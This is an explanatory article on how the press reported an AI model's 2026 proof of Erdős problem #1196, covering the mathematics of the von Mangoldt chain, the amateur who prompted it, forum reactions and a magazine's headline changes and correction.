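# How the press told the story of Erdős problem #1196 and "vibe maths"

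## The problem, the prompt and the first ten days

Erdős problem #1196 is a question in number theory, the study of whole numbers. Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed it in 1966, and it stayed open until April 2026, when an AI model proved that their guess was right. Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, had given the problem to the model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI offered to paying ChatGPT subscribers. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, published on 24 April, brought the result to a wide public, and outlets around the world then retold the story in versions that differ from one another and from the record. The label "vibe maths" spread with the story. It is modelled on "vibe coding" and means giving mathematical problems to an AI and seeing what comes back.

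Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand questions scattered through papers and letters, some with cash prizes. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website, at first for his own use. Problem #1196 takes its number from that site. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 problems by August 2025, when he added a comment section. Amateurs, students and professors soon worked on problems there together. The site marks each problem as open or solved. Bloom explained in October 2025 that "open" means only that he personally knows of no paper with a solution.

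### What the problem asks

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. For example, {4, 5, 6} is primitive, but {4, 5, 8} is not, because 4 divides 8. The prime numbers form a primitive set, since a prime has no divisors except itself and 1. The numbers from 1,001 to 2,000 also form one, since twice the smallest of them is more than 2,000.

Many primitive sets are infinite, so counting members is a poor way to compare them. Erdős instead used a score, the Erdős sum, which adds up 1/(a log a) for every member a, where log is the natural logarithm. For example, {4, 5, 6} scores 1/(4 log 4) + 1/(5 log 5) + 1/(6 log 6), or about 0.40. The set of all primes scores about 1.637. Erdős proved in 1935 that the scores of primitive sets have an upper limit, and he later conjectured that no primitive set scores higher than the primes. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University,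 proved the conjecture in 2022 as part of his doctoral thesis.

Problem #1196 is to find how high the score of a primitive set can go as x grows, if every member must be at least x. The primes no longer score highest under this restriction. Those above 1,000 score only about 0.14 in total, and the thousand numbers from 1,001 to 2,000 score about 0.10. The set of all products of exactly k primes, repeats allowed, can score much higher. Its smallest member is 2^k, so all its members are at least x once k is large enough, and its score approaches 1 as k grows. The limit therefore cannot be below 1.

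Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that it is exactly 1. *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which later set out the proof, expresses this by saying that a primitive set whose members are all at least x scores at most 1 + o(1), where o(1) is an amount that shrinks to zero as x goes to infinity.

The best earlier result was also Lichtman's, an upper bound of about 1.399 on the limit. heise online's *Creative solution* described this as a gap of about 40 percent. The new proof closes the gap and also shows how quickly any excess over 1 must shrink: the score can pass 1 by no more than a fixed multiple of 1/log x. The argument uses random chains of divisors, each of which a primitive set can meet at most once.

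### Price, Barreto and the earlier attempts

Price lives in the southwest of England. Reporters disagree slightly about his schooling. In the Nature feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote that Price has no formal training in mathematics and "has yet to attend university". Quanta Magazine wrote that he studied some mathematics in college and left before finishing. In Britain a college is often a school for 16- to 18-year-olds, so the accounts may both be correct. More importantly, by his own assessment, Price does not know enough mathematics to check the proofs he gets from the models.

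His usual partner, Kevin Barreto, was a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Queens' College, Cambridge. Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, profiled him early in 2026, before #1196. He had started working seriously on Erdős problems in November 2025, after Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, partially solved one of them. Barreto guessed that some of the others might be "within reach of an undergrad". By early December he had solved one without AI and made progress on a second.

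Barreto and Price became friends in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server about AI. In December they started giving ChatGPT batches of Erdős problems. Scientific American reported that they picked the problems at random and used a free version of the chatbot until an AI researcher gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. They soon noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they started "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". To check a proposed solution, Price would paste it into a fresh chat, ask for the errors, and repeat the process until he had a solution that looked workable.

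Early on Christmas morning Barreto announced that, to the best of their knowledge, an AI had for the first time fully solved an open Erdős problem, #333, on its own. A few hours later another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, called it "gut-wrenching" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder. By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to #728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. Nobody could find an earlier proof, although Varsity noted that the arguments resembled older work. Barreto had Aristotle translate the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs line by line.

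By April the two of them had a method, had solved more than one Erdős problem and had been publicly embarrassed. They also had the attention of Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known mathematician alive. Tao was a regular on the site and had come to keep an informal track of what AI could do in mathematics. Lichtman was the natural judge for #1196, since he had tried to prove the conjecture himself and got stuck.

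### Monday 13 April

Price told Scientific American that he entered the problem into ChatGPT on an idle Monday afternoon. A commenter on the site's page for the problem, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, dated the proof to 13 April, which was a Monday, so the day matches. Price said he was unfamiliar with the question and was simply trying Erdős problems on the model, as he did from time to time. That fits everything else known about his habits, but the interview is the only source for his state of mind, and no document from the day could confirm it.

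The prompt is better documented, because a link to the chat is public. Alexeev and colleagues cite the same chat as the "autonomous run" that generated the initial proof. A reader copied the prompt from it into a thread on the discussion site Hacker News, pr337h4m's *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Price began with "don't search the internet". He then described the task as a test of how well the model could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs" for a problem in number theory and primitive sets, and asked for a "full unconditional proof or disproof", meaning one that relies on no unproved assumption. After that he stated the problem and added a reminder that the argument "may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements".

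That transcription leaves out the problem statement, and the rest doesn't indicate that the question was open. The prompt presents it as an exercise with an answer, much as Barreto had described, though one that calls for invention. The ban on searching may have mattered too. One reader in the pr337h4m thread thought it was the key, because a search could have led the model to treat the problem as out of reach. Another replied that the model had learned from the internet anyway. Neither had tested the prompt with and without the ban. The ban makes it unlikely that the model looked up a solution during the run, but it has no bearing on what the model had learned in training.

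The chat log also shows that the model reasoned for 80 minutes and 17 seconds before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reported that the model then took about half an hour to turn its answer into a paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use. That figure comes from Price's rough estimate on the forum.

### The forum and the first reactions

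Price posted the result in the comment thread for #1196 as a "one-shot (supposed) solution in about 80 mins", and contrasted it with other problems on which he had needed many more rounds. "One-shot" means that he sent one prompt and got the proof back without steering the model. Price could not tell whether the proof was correct, and he acknowledged this in the post with the word "supposed". He later used similar language with Scientific American, saying that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution".

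He also sent the solution to Barreto, though it is not clear from the interviews whether he did so before or after the forum post. According to the magazine, Barreto saw that this one was special and notified experts, who quickly took an interest. This step was important because it was the first time anyone with the training to recognise the result had looked at it.

The earliest expert comments are on the forum. Barreto wrote that the model had used a creative technique that mathematicians had overlooked in years of work on the problem. Tao thought the proof had revealed a link between the theory of how whole numbers break up into factors and the theory of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. He wrote that such a link would be a contribution that "goes well beyond the solution of this particular Erdos problem". Both comments were about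 the method rather than whether the proof was correct. Formal verification was still under way when The Decoder quoted them, but it later succeeded, and Bloom now lists the problem as proved and verified in Lean.

On X, Lichtman compared the proof to a new chess opening that players had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". He also said it came from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume that holds the most elegant proof of every theorem. He passed on a reply from Bloom: "perhaps the first Book Proof from AI?"

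Tao suggested on the forum that it would be interesting to see the reasoning that had led the model to its idea. Someone then posted the link to the chat. This must have happened by 17 April, because on that day another user continued the conversation with questions, written by a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, about where the proof had come from. The log was less informative about this than Tao had hoped. He found that the model had thought of using random chains early on, dropped the idea halfway through to look for counterexamples, and later returned to it. But the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool of number theory that is central to the finished proof, appears nowhere in the published reasoning. Tao called the whole "quite a chaotic internal thought process, with many dead ends", and added that a mathematician's first attempts would probably look similar.

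ChatGPT displays only a summary of the model's reasoning. The shared chat is therefore excellent evidence for the wording of the prompt, the time taken and the text of the answer, but poor evidence for how the model found the proof. Any report that describes the moment of discovery goes beyond what the chat shows.

### Early reports, with the model in the lead

The first articles drew on the forum and on X, and they don't mention Price. The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, named GPT-5.4 Pro in its headline and opened by saying that the model had "apparently" solved the problem, found the solution and prepared the paper. It doesn't say that anyone had typed in the problem. The headline's "under two hours" is the 80 minutes plus the half hour for the write-up. The article is short and careful about what was still unverified. It quotes Tao and Barreto, and it mentions that Barreto, who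 was praising an OpenAI model, expected to join OpenAI's AI for Science team soon.

By 15 April the website gentic.news had published a longer piece credited to Smith, *GPT-5.4 Pro Solves 60-Year-Old Erdős Problem #1196, Finds 'Book Proof'*. It is labelled "AI-Generated" and cites an X account called Kimonismus as its source. In its account, the model rejects the approach that everyone had taken since 1935 and discovers a new one. It leaves out the person who prompted the model, saying only that the model "was presented with" the problem. The headline drops Bloom's question mark, though the text keeps a "possibly". The piece also wrongly says that #1196 concerns the "asymptotic density" of primitive sets, roughly the share of all whole numbers that they take up, when the conjecture is about the Erdős sum.

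The press was not alone in emphasising the model. In May, the credit line on Bloom's own page read "solved by GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)". In those first days, the people closest to the work commented on the proof rather than on Price, so a writer who relied on them would have written about the model. A story about Price required an interview with him, which Scientific American did. Its article of 24 April begins "Liam Price just cracked a 60-year-old problem".

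## The proof and what specialists had missed

Just below its headline, Scientific American said that the AI had used "a method no human had thought of". Later in the article, Tao said that the people who had looked at the problem "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Readers can check both mathematical claims by following a few steps, since the proof and the earlier work are public.

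### Chains of divisors

Repeatedly dividing a whole number by one of its factors until you reach 1 gives a chain, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. Of any two numbers in the chain, the smaller divides the larger, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from the chain.

The factor removed at each step can also be chosen at random. Every run of the chain still meets a primitive set at most once, so the probabilities of hitting the set's members add up to at most 1. If the chain hits every number n with probability at least 1/(M n log n), for some constant M, then the Erdős sum of any primitive set is at most M. Proving #1196 this way requires a chain for which M approaches 1 as the numbers considered get larger.

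Lubell had already used random chains in 1966, the year of the conjecture, in a short proof of Sperner's theorem, which limits how many subsets of a finite set one can choose if none may contain another. Alexeev and colleagues describe their own arguments as generalisations of Lubell's. They also point out that a theorem of Richard Stanley's, combined with a standard duality argument, implies that if a bound of this kind holds for all primitive sets, it can be proved with some random chain. So if the conjecture was true, a suitable chain had to exist, and the difficulty was finding it.

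### The old route and its price

In his 1935 argument, Erdős used sets of multiples and did not mention chains. For each member a of a primitive set, he took the multiples of a formed by multiplying it only by primes at least as large as P(a), its largest prime factor. For the set {4, 6, 9}, these are all multiples of 4, the odd multiples of 6 and the odd multiples of 9. They make up 1/4, 1/12 and 1/18 of all whole numbers. No number belongs to two of these groups. The same is true for every primitive set, so the shares can never add up to more than 1.

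A nineteenth-century theorem of Franz Mertens implies that the share belonging to a is approximately 1/(e^γ a log P(a)) when P(a) is large, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and e^γ is about 1.781. Since P(a) is at most a, the share is at least about 1/(e^γ a log a), which gives the bound with M = e^γ.

Alexeev and colleagues reinterpret this as a chain that divides each number by its largest prime factor, which they call the Mertens chain. From 12 it goes to 4, then 2, then 1. It never reaches 6, although 6 also divides 12. A number n belongs to the group of a exactly when the chain starting at n passes through a.

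The constant e^γ comes from this rigid rule. The chain hits n about 12 percent more often than the conjecture requires when the largest prime factor of n is about the square root of n, but only about 56 percent as often as required when that factor is almost as large as n. The bound has to allow for the worst case, so the extra hits on numbers of the first kind don't improve it.

Lichtman (2022), in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, addressed these bad cases. He showed that a primitive set cannot contain many composite numbers whose largest prime factor is only slightly smaller than the number itself. He did this by using the second-largest prime factor as well, which multiplied the bound by π/4 and lowered it from 1.781 to 1.399. He also considered a looser kind of set, defined only by the condition that Erdős's groups of multiples don't overlap, and showed that e^γ is essentially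 the best possible bound for these sets. An argument that uses only the largest prime factor therefore cannot bring the constant down to 1.

### The von Mangoldt chain

The chain in the new proof can remove any prime power q that divides n, and it does so with probability Λ(q)/log n. The von Mangoldt function Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. The probabilities add up to 1 because the values of Λ over all divisors of n add up to log n, which is a compact way of writing that n factors into primes.

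For n = 12 the available prime powers are 2, 3 and 4, and Λ takes the values log 2, log 3 and log 2. Dividing by log 12 gives 0.279, 0.442 and 0.279. The chain therefore goes from 12 to 6 with probability 0.279, to 4 with probability 0.442 and to 3 with probability 0.279. Applying the same rule until the chain reaches 1 gives five possible routes:

| Route from 12 | Mertens chain | Von Mangoldt chain |
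|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 4, 1 | 0 | 0.221 |
| 12, 6, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.171 |
| 12, 6, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.108 |
| 12, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.279 |

Removing the largest prime is still the most likely first step, but the chain can now reach every divisor of 12. This spreads the hits more evenly. With a suitable choice of starting numbers, the chain hits a large number n with probability close to 1/(n log n) whatever its prime factors are, and the factor e^γ disappears.

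The new chain has one defect. On the route 12, 4, 1, it removes 4 in a single step and skips the primes, so it can miss a primitive set that the Mertens chain would have hit. This does not harm the proof of #1196, but some of the later theorems needed extra work because of it.

### The bound as a flow

Alexeev and colleagues also give a short version of the proof that needs no probability. Each number n starts with weight 1/(n log n), which flows down to its divisors in the proportions just described. The amount flowing from nq to n is then Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)).

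The total flow out of n is exactly 1/(n log n), because the proportions add up to 1. The total flow into n comes from all its multiples nq. By another theorem of Mertens, the sum of Λ(q)/q over all q up to y is log y plus a bounded error. The inflow therefore equals the outflow, up to an error of at most a constant times 1/(n log² n).

Suppose A is a primitive set whose members are all at least x. It is enough to treat finite sets, since the score of an infinite set is the limit of the scores of its finite subsets. Let Ω be the set of all numbers from x upwards that divide some member of A, including the members themselves. The small imbalances of the numbers in Ω add up to at most a constant times 1/log x, so the flow into Ω from outside and the flow out of Ω differ by no more than that.

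Each member a of A receives all its flow from outside Ω. If any came from inside, some larger multiple of a would lie in Ω and divide a member b of A. Then a would divide b, which is impossible because A is primitive. Each a therefore brings about 1/(a log a) into Ω, and the total flow into Ω is at least the Erdős sum of A minus a constant times 1/log x. A commenter on Bloom's forum noted that only this step uses the fact that A is primitive.

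All flow out of Ω lands below x. A divisor of a number in Ω also divides a member of A, so it can lie outside Ω only if it is smaller than x. The outflow is therefore at most the total flow across x in the whole network, which does not depend on A. Each n below x receives about 1/(n log x) from numbers at or above x. The sum of 1/n over all n below x is about log x, so the total flow across x is 1 plus an error of at most a constant times 1/log x.

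So the score of A is at most 1 plus a fixed multiple of 1/log x, or 1 + O(1/log x), as the theorem states. Nat Sothanaphan, working with GPT, reduced the constant in the error term to γ, apart from terms that shrink faster. Even that bound may be far from the best possible, because the scores of the best known examples, the products of exactly k primes, approach 1 from below, exponentially fast in k.

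### What else the method proved

The von Mangoldt chain settled three further open questions. The first is problem #1217, which Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi also posed in 1966. Suppose a set contains a positive share Δ of all whole numbers, with each n weighted by 1/(n log n). The three had proved that such a set contains an infinite sequence in which each number divides the next, with at least about (Δ/e^γ) log log x terms up to x for arbitrarily large x. They conjectured that the e^γ, the same constant as before, was unnecessary. The chain removes it here too.

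The odd Banks–Martin conjecture compares primitive sets built from a fixed collection of odd primes. It says that among sets whose members all have at least k prime factors, the set of all products of exactly k of the primes has the highest score. William Banks and Greg Martin originally made the conjecture without restricting it to odd primes, but it fails if the collection may include 2. The proof needed a modified chain that removes one prime at a time, so it cannot skip a number of prime factors. The theorem also implies #1196, but doesn't give the rate at which the excess shrinks.

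The last of the three concerns the number 2. A prime p is "Erdős-strong" if no primitive set of numbers whose least prime factor is p scores more than {p}. Lichtman proved in 2022 that every odd prime is Erdős-strong, but left 2 open. The prime 2 is now proven to be Erdős-strong too, so no primitive set of even numbers scores more than {2}, which scores about 0.721.

Other results were new proofs of old theorems. The most prominent is a much shorter proof of #164, the Erdős primitive set conjecture, which Lichtman had proved four years earlier. The method also gives a quick proof of a 2004 inequality of Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy, though it didn't recover the sharp constant known in a special case. Problem #143, which asks about similar sets of real numbers, remains open. Real numbers have no comparable ordering by divisibility, so it isn't obvious what chain the method would use.

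### How new was it?

The proof's ingredients were familiar. The von Mangoldt function and the theorems of Mertens are standard tools in the study of prime numbers, and mathematicians had used random chains to bound such sets since Lubell. Number theory also had precursors, starting with Erdős's own argument, which can be read as a chain. Tao mentioned another on the forum, a well-known identity that amounts to removing a random prime factor from n, with each distinct prime equally likely. He wrote that random processes of this kind are "secretly present in quite a lot of the analytic number theory literature".

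The new step was to use the von Mangoldt function as the rule for a random chain and to apply that chain to primitive sets. Alexeev and colleagues write that the method "seems to have been overlooked by the prior literature" since 1935. Lichtman is one of them, and few people know that literature better, so this is good evidence that nobody had published the combination, though not that nobody had thought of it. The body of the magazine article is more accurate than the line under its headline. It says that the formula was well known in related areas and that no one had thought to apply it to this type of question. A reader who saw only "a method no human had thought of" might imagine something alien, but a graduate student in number theory could follow the finished argument.

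Tao's description of a "wrong turn at move one" holds up well, although it took some discussion to establish what that move was. In a forum comment quoted by heise online, he wrote that earlier authors had begun by moving the problem to a continuous setting, while the AI stayed with whole numbers. Another commenter couldn't see where in the literature this happened. He pointed out that Erdős's argument sorts whole numbers into groups and was, if anything, "too discrete". Tao then put it differently, saying that the earlier proofs tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one uses all the prime factors.

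Lichtman agreed with this version. He had long wanted to extend his 2022 argument from the two largest primes to the k largest, but this led to an optimisation problem over k-dimensional integrals that looked very hard. He had occasionally asked contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about it, with mixed results for small k. The new proof avoids the integrals, which he compared to cutting the "Gordian knot". His account supports Tao's wording, because the specialists had worked on the problem and had the tools, but they had put their effort into repairing what was lost in a first step that worked fairly well.

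Lichtman's remark that the proof came from The Book is a judgement of taste, but it is easy to understand because the whole flow argument, apart from textbook theorems, fits on a page. He was praising the idea, since he thought the model's own write-up was poor. It is less clear which proof belongs in the Book, as there are now several. One of them adjusts the weights 1/(n log n) slightly so that the flow into and out of every number balances exactly. The adjusted weights of any primitive set then add up to at most 1, with no error term. Barreto and the mathematician Will Sawin independently found the formula for these weights.

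### Was the model lucky?

On the forum, Tao and others tried variations on the chain. One natural variation removes single primes instead of prime powers, so it cannot jump over anything. Barreto found a formula for weights that balance exactly under this rule, but an extra factor for repeated primes meant they no longer stayed close to 1/(n log n), which broke the proof. Tao concluded that the AI had in some sense been "lucky" to find "the one approach that actually worked".

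In a reply, a commenter, apparently Sawin, argued that it was "not exactly luck". Calculating the weight of a number n under the von Mangoldt chain involves the factors of q but never those of n, so if the weights of the larger numbers depend only on their size, the weight of n does too. The commenter also pointed out that a chain can have many systems of balanced weights, and that the awkward factor came from the way Barreto had obtained an explicit formula. Tao accepted this and wrote that the single-prime chain should also have suitable weights, though perhaps with a far messier formula. So the von Mangoldt chain was probably the most convenient choice rather than the only one. The commenter still suspected that the model had found it "with some luck", given how unevenly AI performed on similar problems.

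The chat log can't settle the matter, because the von Mangoldt function never appears in its summary of the reasoning. When the summary returns to random chains, the weights it describes are closer to those of the Mertens chain. The model wrote an account of its own proof days later, but such an account is not a record of what it did. Tao found it "somewhat helpful" but inconclusive on the critical points. He wanted to know where the idea first appeared and why the model kept it when it had dropped so many others.

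Another commenter suggested that the model might have worked backwards, by looking for weights on the divisors of n that add up to something simple. An obvious candidate for the sum is log n, and the von Mangoldt function is the only weighting that produces it. This route is plausible, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers tended to favour it when the commenter went through the proof with it, but there is no evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro took this route on 13 April.

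Repeat runs by Arb Research, a research group, are better evidence. The group gave #1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro ten more times and asked it not to search the internet. Tao read the results quickly and reported that eight runs produced a claimed proof. None highlighted the von Mangoldt chain, but almost all tried to build a random chain that hits each number often enough, and in many the model called this the Lubell method. Several reached the exact inequality with the adjusted weights. Two built their chains from random clocks attached to the primes, a construction Tao liked enough to develop further on the forum.

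This makes pure luck an unlikely explanation. The model may have been lucky to find the particular formula it did in April, but it used a random chain nearly every time, and several such chains work. Tao concluded that the problem becomes "quite tractable" once approached this way, which fits his remark to Scientific American that the problem may have been easier than people expected.

### Why the reports disagree about the method

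Press coverage left it unclear whether the model had used probability or avoided it. Citing commenters on various platforms, Castelvecchi wrote in Nature that people who had tried the problem began by rephrasing it in the language of probability. GPT solved it in its original language, he wrote, but according to Tao its solution implicitly linked numbers and probability. Eight days later, Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) went further, describing the probabilistic framing as Erdős's own and saying that the model had avoided it. The AI-generated article on gentic.news described the model's approach as "purely analytic". However, heise online reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had proposed an approach through Markov chains, a central topic of probability theory, and The Decoder cited Barreto's praise for "the Markov chain technique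 the model used".

Physics World is wrong about how Erdős framed this problem. The conjecture he posed with Sárközy and Szemerédi is an inequality about a sum and doesn't involve probability. His 1935 argument does use the share of whole numbers that falls into each of several groups, which can be read as the probability that a random number lands in that group, but that argument proved an earlier and weaker bound.

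The Nature version is closer. Earlier work did draw on probability, and Lichtman wrote in 2022, on the website of Oxford's mathematics department, that his theorem had emerged from a "key connection to probability". The use of probability therefore doesn't in itself separate the old method from the new one. As Alexeev and colleagues describe it, the old chain involves no randomness after the starting number is chosen, because each number has only one possible successor, while the von Mangoldt chain is random at every step. By that measure the new proof is more probabilistic. But the flow argument proves the same theorem with sums alone, and the flow from one number to another is the weight of the first multiplied by the probability of the step. The articles that called the proof analytic and those that called it a Markov chain were therefore describing the same mathematics, and both descriptions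 are defensible.

Alexeev and colleagues write that output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested the Markov chain method. When Tao announced their paper, he called the switch to the von Mangoldt chain the "key innovation" and credited it to the AI-assisted proofs, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". heise online and The Decoder were thus right about where the central idea came from. The general theory of upward and downward chains, and the link to Erdős's 1935 argument, came from the discussion and the paper that followed.

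## The Scientific American article and the phrase "vibe maths"

In his Scientific American article, Joseph Howlett made four main claims: that Price got the proof from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt, that prominent mathematicians had tried the problem and failed, that the model had apparently solved it with "a totally new method", and that the method may be useful elsewhere. The public chat supports the first claim, and Lichtman's years of work on the problem support the second. The third is fair if a new combination of known tools counts as a new method. The fourth was a forecast that came true within ten days, when Tao announced on 4 May the paper in which Alexeev and colleagues used the same chain to settle three more open questions.

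Howlett left out most of the technical details, including the problem's number, the 80 minutes, the wording of the prompt and the names of Sárközy and Szemerédi. He described the von Mangoldt function only as "a formula that was well known in related parts of math". He also didn't explain who had checked the proof, though readers could guess that it was sound because Tao and Lichtman had shortened it. Such cuts are normal in a general magazine, but they help trace later versions of the story, because a page that mentions the 80 minutes or the Markov chain must have had another source as well.

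The article quotes Tao and Lichtman three times each and Price once. Barreto is mentioned but not quoted. Howlett quoted nobody from OpenAI and no mathematician uninvolved in the work. Tao, Lichtman and Price all co-wrote the May paper, which has eight authors, so none was a detached observer. Tao and Lichtman were still the obvious people to ask, and half of the article's cautions come from them.

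### Where the cautions stand

| Paragraph | Caution |
|---|---|
| 2 | Erdős problems are an imperfect benchmark, and many AI solutions were less original than they first appeared |
| 3 | It is too soon to be certain that the new connection will have broader uses |
| 4 | Tao thinks the problem was "maybe easier than expected" |
| 5 | Price solved the question "or prompted ChatGPT to solve" it |
| 13 | Lichtman calls the raw output of the proof "quite poor" |
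| 14 | Tao thinks "the jury is still out on the long-term significance" |

Four of the six doubts appear in the first five paragraphs, so Howlett didn't bury them. But someone who read only the headline, the line below it and the opening paragraph would have seen only the word "may" in "Experts believe it may have further uses".

One reason for the caution about benchmarks is that Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty and importance, so a count of solved problems means little. Another is that some turn out to have old solutions that nobody had connected with the list. An earlier Scientific American article described how the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney came upon problem #339 and thought it looked too approachable to still be open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a solution in the literature, but this time he tried ChatGPT. A better example is Barreto's Christmas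 announcement about #333, which Erdős had settled in 1977. Howlett credited Barreto and Price with having "jump-started the AI-for-Erdős craze" but didn't mention that episode.

The third paragraph then opens with the statement that the new solution "is different". The caution therefore also builds up the new result, since the weaknesses of earlier results make it look stronger. The contrast was justified, because specialists had worked on #1196 and nobody has found an earlier proof.

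Tao's remark about the jury was about how much the result would matter in the long run, not whether the proof was correct, though it is easy to misread out of context. He made it after calling the result "a nice achievement". His other remark, that the problem may have been easier than people expected, is more deflating. Scientific American returned to that idea in July, when it reported on an AI-generated proof about covering networks with loops and suggested that AI companies keep finding "easy" problems "disguised as hard ones", which humans could have solved but never did.

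Howlett was less restrained in places. He called the model's contribution a "cognitive leap", which is a claim about how the model reached its idea. The summary of its reasoning in the public chat is too incomplete to support that claim.

### Two headlines

The article's current headline is "An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI". An earlier headline was "Amateur armed with ChatGPT 'vibe-maths' a 60-year-old problem". The earlier wording remains in the article's web address and in the source list of The Slop News, a self-described AI-driven newsroom.

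The magazine appears to have changed the headline within about two days of publishing the article on Friday 24 April. In a copy of the pr337h4m thread from Sunday 26 April, a three-hour-old comment by a user called cubefox quotes the present wording as the "current headline". The old headline may still have been on the page on Saturday, when pr337h4m posted the thread, because the thread's title begins with that headline's first four words, "Amateur armed with ChatGPT". But pr337h4m could also have taken those words from the web address, so the thread's title doesn't reliably narrow the two-day window. The window itself is also uncertain, because news sites often give one article different headlines for the page, for search engines and for social media.

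The magazine added an editor's note to the article on 28 April, but the note doesn't mention the headline, so the reason for the change is unknown. The magazine may have changed it because the new version makes sense to people who have never heard of vibe coding.

In the old headline, "vibe-maths" is a verb. Americans write "math", as the magazine does in the present headline, so the final s is a verb ending, like the s in "he solves a problem". The verb is easy to mistake for a noun because "maths" is the British word for "math". Several later pages used it as one, and people are more likely to try to define a noun than a playful verb.

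Both headlines make the amateur their subject, presenting the AI as his weapon in one and his adviser in the other. The line underneath reads "A ChatGPT AI has proved a conjecture", so the reader learns first that Price solved the problem and then that the AI did. Howlett handled this better in his fifth paragraph, writing that Price had solved the question "or prompted ChatGPT to solve" it.

On Hacker News, cubefox thought it would be more honest to write that an AI had solved the problem "after being asked by amateur", and compared the magazine's version to crediting a professor who had only given the problem to a graduate student. Another user, ngruhn, defended the emphasis, arguing that experts had guided the AI in some earlier solutions and the news here was that none had. That is a reasonable defence of "amateur" in the headline, but it doesn't justify "solved". In May, Nature acknowledged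 both the amateur and the AI, writing that Price "got the popular artificial-intelligence tool to solve" the problem. Scientific American's headline for its July story credited ChatGPT.

The word "amateur" also caused some confusion. One Hacker News reader asked how someone without advanced training could pose the question. Another concluded that Price and Barreto must both be students or graduates in mathematics, and held to this after a third pointed out that the article describes only Barreto that way. Varsity had earlier called Price "a hobbyist mathematician", which is perhaps clearer because it conveys both that he had no professional standing and that he had been trying such problems for months. Someone who read only the headline could easily think he had never tried one before.

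### The correction of 28 April

In an editor's note of 28 April, the magazine said it had edited the article "to correct the description of the Erdős sum" and to clarify Lichtman's full name, but it didn't give the old wording. A summary on another site, Tech & Business' *Amateur uses ChatGPT to solve 60-year-old Erdős mathematics problem*, was online by 26 April and seems to preserve the substance of the original description.

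According to that summary, Erdős showed that "the biggest the sum could be was about 1.6", and he guessed that "the lowest this score could be was exactly one". The magazine's text now says only that he showed the sum "had a maximum possible value", and that he guessed that for ever larger numbers "the maximum score would drop to exactly one". The summary also calls the Stanford mathematician "Jared Lichtman", while the magazine now has "Jared Duker Lichtman". Both differences match the note. The summary isn't an exact copy, and it makes at least one mistake of its own by attributing Lichtman's remark about the raw output to Tao. But it is unlikely to have gone wrong independently on the same points that the magazine later corrected.

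Both statements about the sum were wrong. The figure of 1.6 is the score of the set of all primes, rounded down. Erdős's 1935 proof showed only that some upper limit exists, and Lichtman dates the question of whether the primes have the highest score to 1986. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that Lichtman and Carl Pomerance, his adviser at Dartmouth College, lowered the best proven limit to about 1.78 in 2019, which the mathematician Greg Martin described as only about 10 percent too high. Nobody knew the maximum was about 1.6 until Lichtman proved it in 2022. The early wording also made the conjecture sound pointless, because the primes' score can be calculated, and if Erdős had already found the maximum, checking whether the two matched would have taken only arithmetic.

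The second mistake was more serious because it reversed the meaning of #1196. A set containing a single number is primitive because that number has no other member to divide. The set {1,000} scores 1/(1,000 log 1,000), or about 0.00014, and larger numbers score even less. Scores can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero, and the conjecture is about how high they can go.

The error could easily have come from dropping one word. As x grows, the highest possible score falls towards 1 but never below it. If a writer or editor shortens "the lowest the maximum score can get" to "the lowest the score can get", an upper limit on scores becomes a lower one. The corrected sentence restores the word "maximum" and is accurate, but by the time it appeared, other sites had copied the uncorrected description.

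The correction matters mainly to readers who wanted to know what had been proved. For the first few days, the most prominent article about the result apparently gave them a false statement, to which the set {4, 5, 6}, with a score of about 0.40, is a counterexample. The correction doesn't affect whether the proof is right or who deserves credit for it.

### From "vibe coding" to "vibe proving"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 to describe writing software by talking to an AI model and accepting the code it produces. *1967 was the Summer of Love* (2025), from the marketing technology blog chiefmartec, quotes his original post, "I just see stuff, say stuff, run stuff, and copy paste stuff", to which he added that the result mostly works. By August 2025, chiefmartec was calling "vibe" the latest AI buzzword and noting that it was vague enough for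 "anyone selling anything" to use. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes the general pattern as stating what you want in plain language, leaving the execution to the AI, and steering it by judging the results.

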